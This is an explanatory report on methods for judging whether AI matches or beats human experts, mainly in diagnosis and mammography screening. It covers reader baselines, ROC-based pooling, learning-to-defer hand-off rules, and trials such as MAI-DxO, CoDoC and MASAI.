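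Some comparisons score an AI against doctors' decisions, which is a problem when the doctors were wrong. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* measured how far the recommendations of four AI systems agreed with what doctors at one hospital had decided. An AI that disagreed with a doctor would lose marks even if it was right, so this method cannot show that an AI is better. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, which tests a system called MIRA, takes its reference answers from hospital records. This is reasonable for the diagnosis, which the hospital had time to confirm, but the records of first-day tests and drugs show only what the doctors chose, which may not have been best.

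Patient outcomes are a more independent standard. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, asked three models from around 2024 to recommend treatment for 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer, then compared the recommendations with the doctors' decisions and with how long the patients lived. However, doctors choose treatments partly by how strong the patient is, so if patients who received the treatment a model recommended lived longer, they may have been healthier to begin with.

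### Which people to compare with

"Better than people" could mean better than the average worker, a specialist, the best person available or whoever would otherwise do the job, and these people's performance can differ widely. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave 21 doctors a set of very hard cases. The doctors diagnosed 19.9% correctly on average, but the best got 41%. An AI that scored 30% would have done better than the average doctor but worse than the best.

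For a decision about automation, the most useful baseline is the person who would otherwise handle the case, with the tools they normally use. That person may change from one part of the job to the next. A family doctor treats a sore throat but refers a suspected rare cancer to a cancer specialist, so the AI has to beat the family doctor at the first and the specialist at the second. A study that uses only family doctors will have too weak a baseline for the cases they would have referred. But a remote clinic may have no specialist, so the same AI could be good enough for that clinic and not for a city hospital.

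A hospital that wants to replace a whole team with an AI should weight each member's results by the number of cases they handle. If it could instead send every difficult case to its best reader, it should compare the AI with that reader.

Some studies test more than one group of people, so a hospital can look at the results for the group most like its own staff. The MIRA study recruited four fully qualified doctors with 7 to 11 years' experience, and a second group of six that included four trainees. Four doctors are too few to represent specialists in general. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave the same 40 cases to 27 mid-level and 15 senior orthopaedic doctors.

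Small studies can also miss differences in ability. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* compared nine models with senior doctors, fellows and trainees on questions about breast cancer, and found no significant difference between any model and any group of doctors, even though the weakest model averaged 2.35 points and the senior doctors averaged 2.81. One small model got 3 points, apparently the maximum, on every question. The test was too short or too easy to distinguish good performance from mediocre performance, so it gives little support for non-inferiority.

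### Averaging several readers

Combining several doctors' results by averaging their sensitivities and specificities separately makes the doctors look worse than they are whenever they use different thresholds.

Suppose two radiologists are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but one reports a tumour only when fairly sure and the other reports anything suspicious.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
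|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Suspicious radiologist | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| Simple average of the two | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Equally skilled radiologist with a threshold in between | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| AI | 83.0% | 83.0% |

The AI beats the simple average on both measures, but it is less skilled than either radiologist. If the AI moved its threshold to match the cautious radiologist's specificity, it would catch about 66% of tumours, compared with the radiologist's 69%. If it matched the suspicious radiologist's specificity, it would catch 92% instead of 93%. (These figures assume that the evidence in sick and healthy patients follows two bell curves of equal width.)

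As a reader of fixed skill moves the threshold, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity trace out an *ROC curve*, the curve in "area under the curve". The curve bulges towards perfect performance, so the average of two points on it lies inside the bulge. If two equally skilled readers use different thresholds, their simple average therefore describes a reader worse than either of them.

*Docs are ROCs* (2020) recommends a remedy from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines results from many studies. Studies of a medical test also use different thresholds, so statisticians fit a summary ROC curve through their results. Researchers can treat each doctor as a separate study, fit a curve in the same way, and compare it with the AI's curve. In the example, this amounts to converting each sensitivity to a normal score (0.5 and 1.5), averaging the scores to get 1, and converting back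 to get 84.1%. The hip-fracture comparison described earlier used a method that avoids the same bias.

In *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019), a model predicted birth defects with an AUC of 0.677, and the doctors' pooled result lay significantly below the model's curve. Part of that gap could have come from pooling the results of doctors who used different thresholds.

The bias is probably largest in subdomains where doctors disagree about how much evidence justifies a positive report, such as faint fractures. Those subdomains also tend to have few cases, which makes each doctor's result, and therefore the fitted curve, less reliable. Researchers should show the individual doctors' results beside any summary.

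### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The bias does not arise when each case has one open-ended answer that is either right or wrong. Microsoft used this scoring to compare doctors with its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It published the results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

Nori and colleagues describe the method in an earlier version of the study. They used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient, and the doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If they order a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because the reply "not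 available" would hint that this line of investigation was wrong. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

A second language model, the judge, marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. When doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

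MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, who keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, object to wasteful tests and check the work. The human doctors in the 2025 version worked alone. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. They had unlimited time and could order any number of tests, but the researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the cases and their answers are online.

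In practice, doctors look things up, and the *Science* version also tested doctors who could. The table shows its results, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex cases, doctors with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
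| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so the choice of tools matters to the baseline. But those 14 points closed less than a quarter of the gap.

A bigger limitation is that the study included no specialists. A hospital would not normally leave such cases to one generalist, and Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master them all. They ask whether the system should be compared with an individual or with a whole team of generalists and specialists, but the study does not include a team. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO has a wider command of medicine than a generalist, but much weaker evidence that it would beat a neurologist at neurology.

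None of the journal cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. A doctor who always suspected something rare would have an advantage on them. MAI-DxO led on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, so it is unlikely to be good only at puzzles.

Even so, two broad groups of cases could easily hide a part of the job where the system is weak. The hypothetical example below shows one way to get the emergency result.

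| Emergency cases | Share | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of case | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| All other cases | 80% | 85% | 39% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 47% |

Doctors could be 20 points better than the AI on a fifth of emergency patients, and the totals Microsoft reported would be the same. Nothing suggests that such a group exists, but the AI's overall lead of 33 points doesn't rule it out.

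Results for each specialty or disease would help to settle this, and they require fairly few cases when the gap is large. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study needs only about 15 cases per side to show that a system is better when the true scores are 83% and 36%, and about 32 when they are 80% and 47%. In principle, 304 cases could therefore support separate tests of perhaps 20 specialties, if the wider gap held in all of them. The 2025 version could not have supported this, because its doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases. They made 764 diagnoses in total, but dividing the 56 cases among ten specialties would have left only five or six in each.

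Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. The study would show where the system is weak only if it enrolled enough patients of each kind and reported the results for each kind separately.

### Diagnosis, treatment and triage

An AI that diagnoses disease better than doctors may be worse at another part of their work. In Nori and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's model o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly without MAI-DxO's panel of imaginary doctors, far more than the human doctors did. But it ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case, compared with the doctors' $2,963. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed the higher cost. With the panel and a budget, the same model diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly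 and spent about $2,400 per case, so better instructions brought its costs below the doctors' without a new model.

Other researchers have tested language models on real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel, published in *Science* in April. They graded diagnoses by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, at three points between triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, and admission to the hospital. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. It also matched and often outperformed both doctors and the older GPT-4 at deciding how to manage patients' care.

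Some doctors doubt that this second result will carry over to practice. Andrew Parsons, a medical educator at the University of Virginia, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that diagnosis and management are different skills. Doctors diagnose largely by matching symptoms to a familiar pattern, and language models are very good at patterns. Managing a patient's care requires setting priorities under uncertainty, and there may be several defensible choices. Parsons concludes that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

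Management is a different task, and it is harder both to do and to score. But if pattern-matching explained everything, o1 should have done badly on management, and it didn't. A more likely explanation is that a written case already contains most of what matters to the decision, whereas in a clinic somebody has to find out what care the patient can afford, will agree to and can get to.

The AMIE study supports this explanation. AMIE had beaten primary care doctors at both diagnosis and management in earlier simulations. In the clinic, the overall quality of AMIE's diagnoses and plans did not differ significantly from that of the doctors', but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The researchers think AMIE considered a wider range of diseases because it had less information about each patient, and so proposed more expensive investigations. Giving it access to the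 medical record might therefore help as much as using a better model. The study had no randomised comparison group, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Models can also be uneven within diagnosis. A *differential diagnosis* is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, from which the doctor picks the most likely. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared doctors with DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 at writing records for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's differential diagnoses were almost perfect, averaging 4.98 points, and both models beat the doctors at predicting how patients would fare. But the doctors were significantly better at stating the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right disease in the list without putting it first, which would be harmless if a doctor read the list but dangerous if a hospital automatically acted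 on the first entry.

Arya Rao and colleagues found the reverse in another 2026 study. Leading models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis and worse at the differential, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). The two studies used different patients and different marking schemes, so both may be right. An organisation can't assume that an AI system's weakness with one kind of patient will appear with another, even when the skill has the same name.

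Rao and colleagues summarise each model with a single number based on the area of a polygon whose corners are its scores in five areas of clinical reasoning. If the five axes are evenly spaced, the area as a share of the maximum is

(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

where each r is a score between 0 and 1. A model that scores 0.8 in every area gets 0.64. One that scores 0.9 in four areas and 0.4 in the fifth gets 0.63, almost the same, although it fails most of the time in one area. Like the jaggedness index, this number cannot replace the separate scores.

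Newer models have clearly improved at diagnosis. On the *New England Journal* cases, GPT-4o got 49.3% right and o3, released about a year later, got 78.6%. It is less clear whether they have caught up in the parts of the job where doctors did better. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the poisoning and primary care comparisons with current models.

### The management consultants

The experiment that popularised the phrase "jagged technological frontier" tested people with AI assistance, not AI on its own. It studied consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues), in March 2026.

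Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 small tasks to develop a new product and plan its launch. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

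Other consultants analysed a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To find the right answer, the consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with remarks in interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, which is 19 percentage points lower on average.

The experiment did not test GPT-4 alone, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 would have done better or worse than consultants at either kind of work. It does show that AI advice can lead skilled people to a wrong answer on a problem that most of them could have solved unaided. This is a warning to any organisation that expects its staff to notice when the AI is working on a part of the job it does badly.

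The 19-point figure does not show how common such problems are, because the researchers chose this problem to be difficult for the model. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current system might well solve the problem. The design is still worth copying. An organisation can ask its staff which tasks they expect the AI to get wrong, include those tasks in the test and report the results separately.

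### A comparison across occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compared AI with professionals in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their real work. In October 2025, the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of the experts and improving roughly linearly over time. If that trend continued, the best models have very likely passed the experts overall by now.

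Researchers often summarise such comparisons with a *win rate*, the share of tasks on which graders prefer the AI's work. A win rate pooled across occupations can hide weak areas. An overall rate of 60% could mean 60% in every occupation, or 90% in half of them and 30% in the other half.

Separate win rates for each occupation solve this problem only if there are enough tasks. OpenAI released 220 GDPval tasks to the public, an average of five per occupation. Suppose each of the 44 occupations has five tasks and the AI's true win rate is 50% in all of them. By luck alone, about eight occupations would show a win rate of 20% or lower, and another eight would show 80% or higher. A ranking of occupations based on these tasks could therefore show large differences where none exist. Measuring one occupation's win rate to within about 10 percentage points takes close to 100 tasks.

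A win rate also doesn't measure how badly the AI loses. An AI that writes a slightly better report than a lawyer nine times and invents a legal precedent the tenth time has a win rate of 90%. An average over the test's tasks also doesn't weight them by how often they come up in deployment.

Covering more occupations is not enough to show that a system is better than people in every part of a job. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 further occupations, or just over two tasks each. The median new task would take an expert 4.0 hours and comes with six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval. These differences may matter more than the difference in occupation, because a system could do well on short tasks with one file and badly on long tasks with many, whatever the occupation.

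The consultants' experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 helped consultants with the product launch but made their work on the business problem worse, even though both tasks belong to the same occupation. A single win rate for management consultants would have averaged the two results. An employer would learn more by grouping its own tasks by length, number of sources used and how serious a mistake would be, then comparing the AI with its staff in each group.

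## Simulations of handing weak parts back to people

An AI system that is worse than people at part of a job can still do the rest, if a hand-off rule sends the cases that people handle better to them. Researchers usually test such rules by simulation. They take past cases for which they know the correct answer, the AI's answer and what a person decided at the time, and calculate what would have happened if the rule had chosen between the AI's answer and the person's.

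### Fixed, confidence-based and learned rules

A fixed rule sends every case in a subdomain, such as X-rays of children, to people. Staff can easily understand the rule and check that it is working. But somebody must already know that the AI is weak in that subdomain and be able to recognise its cases as they arrive, which is easy with X-rays of children but hard with faint fractures.

A confidence-based rule lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. The medical news site AJMC describes such a rule for mammograms. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the AI puts the probability of cancer at 50%. The AI was uncertain about 61.9% of examinations. The rates of cancer detection and recall (calling women back for more tests) were about the same as when two radiologists read every mammogram. But 19% of recalls came from the AI alone, and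 most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

Researchers sometimes choose the threshold to meet a workload target. One simulation listed in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* set it so that the AI would clear about half of all examinations automatically. A threshold based on workload or the AI's confidence doesn't account for how well people do on the same cases.

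In *learning to defer*, a learned rule uses the past errors of both the AI and people to predict whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right.

### The learning-to-defer objective

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the aim formally. Let X be what the AI can see of a case, Y the correct answer, h(X) the AI's answer and M the person's answer. The rule r(X) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it. The aim is to choose h and r to minimise

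P(h(X) ≠ Y and r(X) = 0) + P(M ≠ Y and r(X) = 1)

This is the share of cases that the AI keeps and gets wrong, plus the share that the person receives and gets wrong. Developers can add a cost for the person's time or make some errors count more than others. With equal costs, the best rule hands over a case when

P(M = Y | X) ≥ maxᵧ P(Y = y | X)

The left side is the chance that the person is right about a case that looks like this to the AI, and the right side is the chance that the AI's best answer is right. The person may be more likely to be right because they know something that isn't in X, such as how the patient looks.

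This objective is hard for a computer to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the AI can give. Training rewards the AI for favouring the correct answer on every case, and for favouring "defer" on cases the person got right. They prove that this leads to the best rule in the ideal case, where the model can represent any pattern.

A simpler method is to train the AI first, then compare its confidence with an estimate of the person's. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. People are perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI is too simple to do well on both. It does well on neither group when trained alone, but training it together with the handover rule lets it concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to people. An AI trained this way could be dangerous if an organisation later used it without the people. Hospitals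 also usually can't retrain a commercial product, so they can train only the rule.

### The worked example with an imperfect rule

In the example of 10,000 cases, a perfect rule sent people only the 400 slice cases. Suppose a more realistic rule sends them 300 of those cases and 480 of the other 9,600. People make 30 errors on the 300 slice cases and 38 on the 480 others. The AI makes 30 errors on the 100 slice cases it keeps and 361 on the remaining 9,120 cases, for a total of about 459 errors by people and the AI together.

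| | Cases people handle | Errors | Errors, if slice errors count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 500 | 1,580 |
| People alone | 10,000 | 800 | 1,160 |
| Perfect rule | 400 | 420 | 780 |
| Rule that catches 300 slice cases | 780 | 459 | 999 |
| Rule that catches 100 slice cases | 780 | 507 | 1,407 |

The last rule gives people just as much work, but the AI does most of that work better, so total errors are slightly higher than for the AI alone. Handing over a slice case prevents 0.2 errors on average, while handing over an ordinary case adds about 0.04. A rule therefore reduces the plain count of errors only if at least one in six of the cases it hands over belongs to the slice. If slice errors count ten times as much, one in fifty is enough.

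These figures assume that error rates do not depend on which cases the rule picks. For example, they assume that the AI is right about 70% of the slice cases it keeps, and that people do as well on a short list of selected cases as on the full list. Both assumptions could easily be wrong.

### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) reports an early medical test, on past cases, of a system called CoDoC. The researchers were mostly at Google and DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

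CoDoC works with an AI that nobody can modify. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how much better or worse clinicians do than the AI at each score, then hands clinicians the cases with scores at which they do better. Because few patients in a screening programme have the disease, the raw estimates are noisy, so CoDoC smooths them.

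The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers tuned CoDoC on other women's mammograms, either to find more cancers or to raise fewer false alarms.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
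| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with one reader, to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with one reader, for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last version is the most impressive because it was at least as good as two readers on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with two readers, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%.

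Some of their other claims depend on a generous margin, because they counted a result as non-inferior if it was less than five percentage points worse. Two readers raised a false alarm for 3.9% of healthy women, so a rule could more than double that rate and still pass. They also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than two readers, at 15% of a single reader's workload. But the version with that workload had a sensitivity 3.2 points lower than two readers, equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

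CoDoC also helped with a different AI at a US hospital. Specificity rose from 84.5% for radiologists to 90.9% with CoDoC, at the same sensitivity and with about half the readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers.

The results were mixed for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not improve the two best ones. To find out why, the researchers fitted a more flexible version to the test cases themselves. Despite this unfair advantage, it still barely improved on the AI alone, so no rule based only on those systems' scores could have helped much, though one that also used other facts, such as the patient's age, might have.

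### Hand-off performance by subgroup

Dvijotham and colleagues checked CoDoC's results by age and breast density. In women over 70, the AI alone had significantly lower specificity than the reader. CoDoC handed more of these women's mammograms to the reader, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC still did no better than the reader. A fixed rule that sent every woman over 70 to the reader would have matched the reader, so each subdomain still needs testing even when the handover rule is learned.

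Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, built a hand-off system designed to be fair across groups. It trains a separate model for each group, such as men and women, and learns when to use each model, a clinician or a combination. It doesn't require the patient's group as an input when in use. On four sets of medical images, its AUC, penalized for gaps between groups and averaged over different amounts of human work, was 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best rival's.

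The clinicians in that test were simulated, and their errors were random, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge was a simplification. Real clinicians make more errors on some cases than on others, often the same cases that an AI gets wrong. The researchers also chose roughly how accurate the simulated clinicians would be, so the test cannot show that real people would do better in any group.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. When the rule could also send a case to a radiologist who saw the AI's suggestions, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

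The best version needed only the name of the disease as input, and adding the image did not improve it. It was in effect a fixed rule that assigned each disease to the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI help. This is encouraging for organisations that prefer a rule they can write down. But the gain is surprisingly large, because each of the three options was only about 92% accurate overall. The study also used few X-rays, and Sun and colleagues combined the readings of several radiologists into one, which hides differences between them.

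### Confident errors

A rule that hands cases to people when the AI's confidence is low will miss errors the AI makes with high confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model decline to answer when unsure generally raises its average accuracy but can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups.

Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 cases right in one part of a job, and is confident about 36 of its correct answers and 24 of its 30 errors. If it hands the 40 cases it is unsure about to people, it keeps 60 cases and gets 24 of them wrong, so its accuracy falls to 60%. People who are 90% accurate would make four errors on the other 40, for a total of 28 errors. Handing over 40 cases at random would have led to fewer errors, about 22 in total.

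*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* also reports that the method can work well when the model is already equally accurate in every group. This finding is little help with a weak subdomain, where the model is less accurate. An organisation that knows about a weak subdomain would do better to add a fixed rule for it and to check the AI's confident answers separately in each subdomain.

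People may also find the AI's uncertain cases difficult. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) tested rules for handing photographs to a specialist in dogs. On photographs of other things, the model was 67.1% accurate and the specialist 38.3%. When a confidence-based rule handed over three quarters of these photographs, accuracy fell to 43.8%, whereas handing over the same share at random gave 45.5%. Many of the photographs that confused the model probably confused the specialist too. A fixed quota for human review can therefore lower accuracy in subdomains where the AI is better.

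### When people see only the hard cases

In most simulations, people originally read the hard cases mixed in with many easy ones. According to AuntMinnie, researchers who ran one mammogram simulation acknowledged that they could not tell how radiologists would perform reading only the most suspicious 30%.

Radiologists' performance could get better or worse. With fewer cases, they can take more time over each, and they may look harder if they expect to find more disease. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculated how much such an improvement could matter. They simulated an AI that cleared low-risk mammograms in a set of 114,229, of which 864 showed a cancer diagnosed within a year.

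| | AI clears 36% | AI clears 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI clears by mistake | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers the radiologists had missed among the remaining mammograms | 129 | 66 |

If the AI clears 36% of mammograms, radiologists can make up for its mistakes by finding 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed, or about 23%. If it clears 75%, even finding all 66 missed cancers would not make up for its mistakes. Nobody knows how much radiologists would actually improve, and Bernstein and colleagues use 30% only as an illustration. They add that radiologists might also recall more healthy women if they know the AI has selected the cases.

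Radiologists might read less accurately if they were given only hard cases, because a list of hard cases is tiring. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read examinations that the AI had labelled normal and 67 seconds to read the others. Removing the normal ones, which made up 56.7% of the total, would therefore save only about 43% of the reading time. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and the recall rate 15.0% lower. This calculation also assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations just as well.

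*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper about the UK, warns that a list full of complex cases could cause fatigue and errors, and that radiologists who rarely see a healthy chest may lose their sense of what is normal. It suggests more frequent breaks and mixing some normal X-rays back into the list.

Some newer rules are meant to allow for such changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy declines as the workload grows, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose accuracy changes over time. A hospital would still have to measure how quickly its own staff tire.

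In the worked example, people make 68 errors on the 780 cases they receive under the rule, and the AI would have made about 109. Their error rate on those cases could therefore rise from 8.7% to about 14% before the hospital would do better to use the AI alone.

Handing cases to people can also lose the benefit of a good AI. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* analysed 93,319 X-rays from clinics in Yichang, China, which included 273 cases of tuberculosis. The AI flagged 229 of them and the radiologists found only 70. If radiologists read only the X-rays that the AI flagged, their workload would fall by 85.5%. But the clinics would find between 25.6% and 83.9% of cases, depending on how often the radiologists accepted the AI's flags. Only 1.7% of those flags were correct, so radiologists would have some reason to doubt them.

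### Fading skills

People may get worse at work they no longer do, which matters if the AI fails or a new kind of case appears. The UK paper raises this concern particularly about trainees, who learn to recognise a healthy chest by seeing many normal X-rays. It proposes giving trainees teaching lists of normal X-rays, or having them write a second report on X-rays that the AI has called normal. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure any loss of skill.

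People can get practice without making the results less accurate. In the worked example, sending them a random 500 of the ordinary cases would add about 20 errors if their answers replaced the AI's. If the AI's answers stood unless a further check showed they were wrong, the only drawback would be the staff time. The 500 cases would also keep the human baseline up to date in subdomains that the AI has taken over, where the hospital would otherwise have no recent record of how well its staff perform.

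## Randomised trials

Researchers who simulate hand-off rules have to assume that people would read the remaining cases as well as before. In a randomised trial, they measure this instead. They randomly assign patients to the AI-supported service or the usual one, so the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference between the groups then comes from the AI or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck could plausibly produce.

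A randomised trial tests the whole service as it runs, including when radiologists are tired or ignore warnings. It can also use outcomes that don't depend on the judgement of the radiologists or the AI. Archives tend to leave out tumours that everyone missed, but trial researchers can wait for those to appear, since a missed cancer often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

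Researchers in Sweden waited in this way in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

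In one group, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues had already reported that the AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the other group's 109,692.

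The table gives the final results, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

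The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard screening. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed narrowly. About two more interval cancers in the AI-supported group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.2. The 12% reduction in interval cancers often described in news reports could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the trial was not large enough to show superiority.

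The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. The published figures imply 420 known cancers in the AI-supported group (338 found at screening and 82 interval cancers) and 355 in the other group (262 and 93). AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later.

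Luck may explain some of the other 65 cancers. Most would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. All of them raise the measured sensitivity, which would have been about 77% without them. That is still higher than 73.8%, but the gain is half as large. Finding a cancer years early may save a life, or it may lead to treatment the woman never needed. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of MASAI's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

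### Results for each subgroup

Gommers and colleagues had planned to compare sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. The improvement was consistent across age and density. It appeared for *invasive* cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue, but not for *in-situ* cancers, which have not.

AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) gives the percentages for invasive cancers, and Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives those for in-situ cancers. These percentages and the number of interval cancers of each type are enough to work out the counts and approximate confidence intervals.

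| Cancers | AI-supported | Standard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) | +7 (1 to 13) |
| Invasive | 270 of 345 (78.3%) | 217 of 306 (70.9%) | +7 (1 to 14) |
| In situ | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 45 of 49 (91.8%) | −1 (−11 to 9) |

The result for in-situ cancers rests on only seven missed cancers in the AI-supported group and four in the standard-reading group. It is compatible with AI-supported screening being anywhere from eleven percentage points worse to nine points better. Sensitivity can also be misleading here, because AI-supported screening found 68 in-situ cancers, about 50% more than the 45 found by standard reading, yet its sensitivity was slightly lower.

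The most striking subgroup result is for women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read because dense tissue can hide a tumour. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI support and 60.0% without. An 11-point gain would matter a lot for these women, but it would be statistically significant only if each group included about 140 cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, at least a third of all the cancers in the trial. With a more plausible 40 in each group, the confidence interval would run from about 10 points worse to 32 points better.

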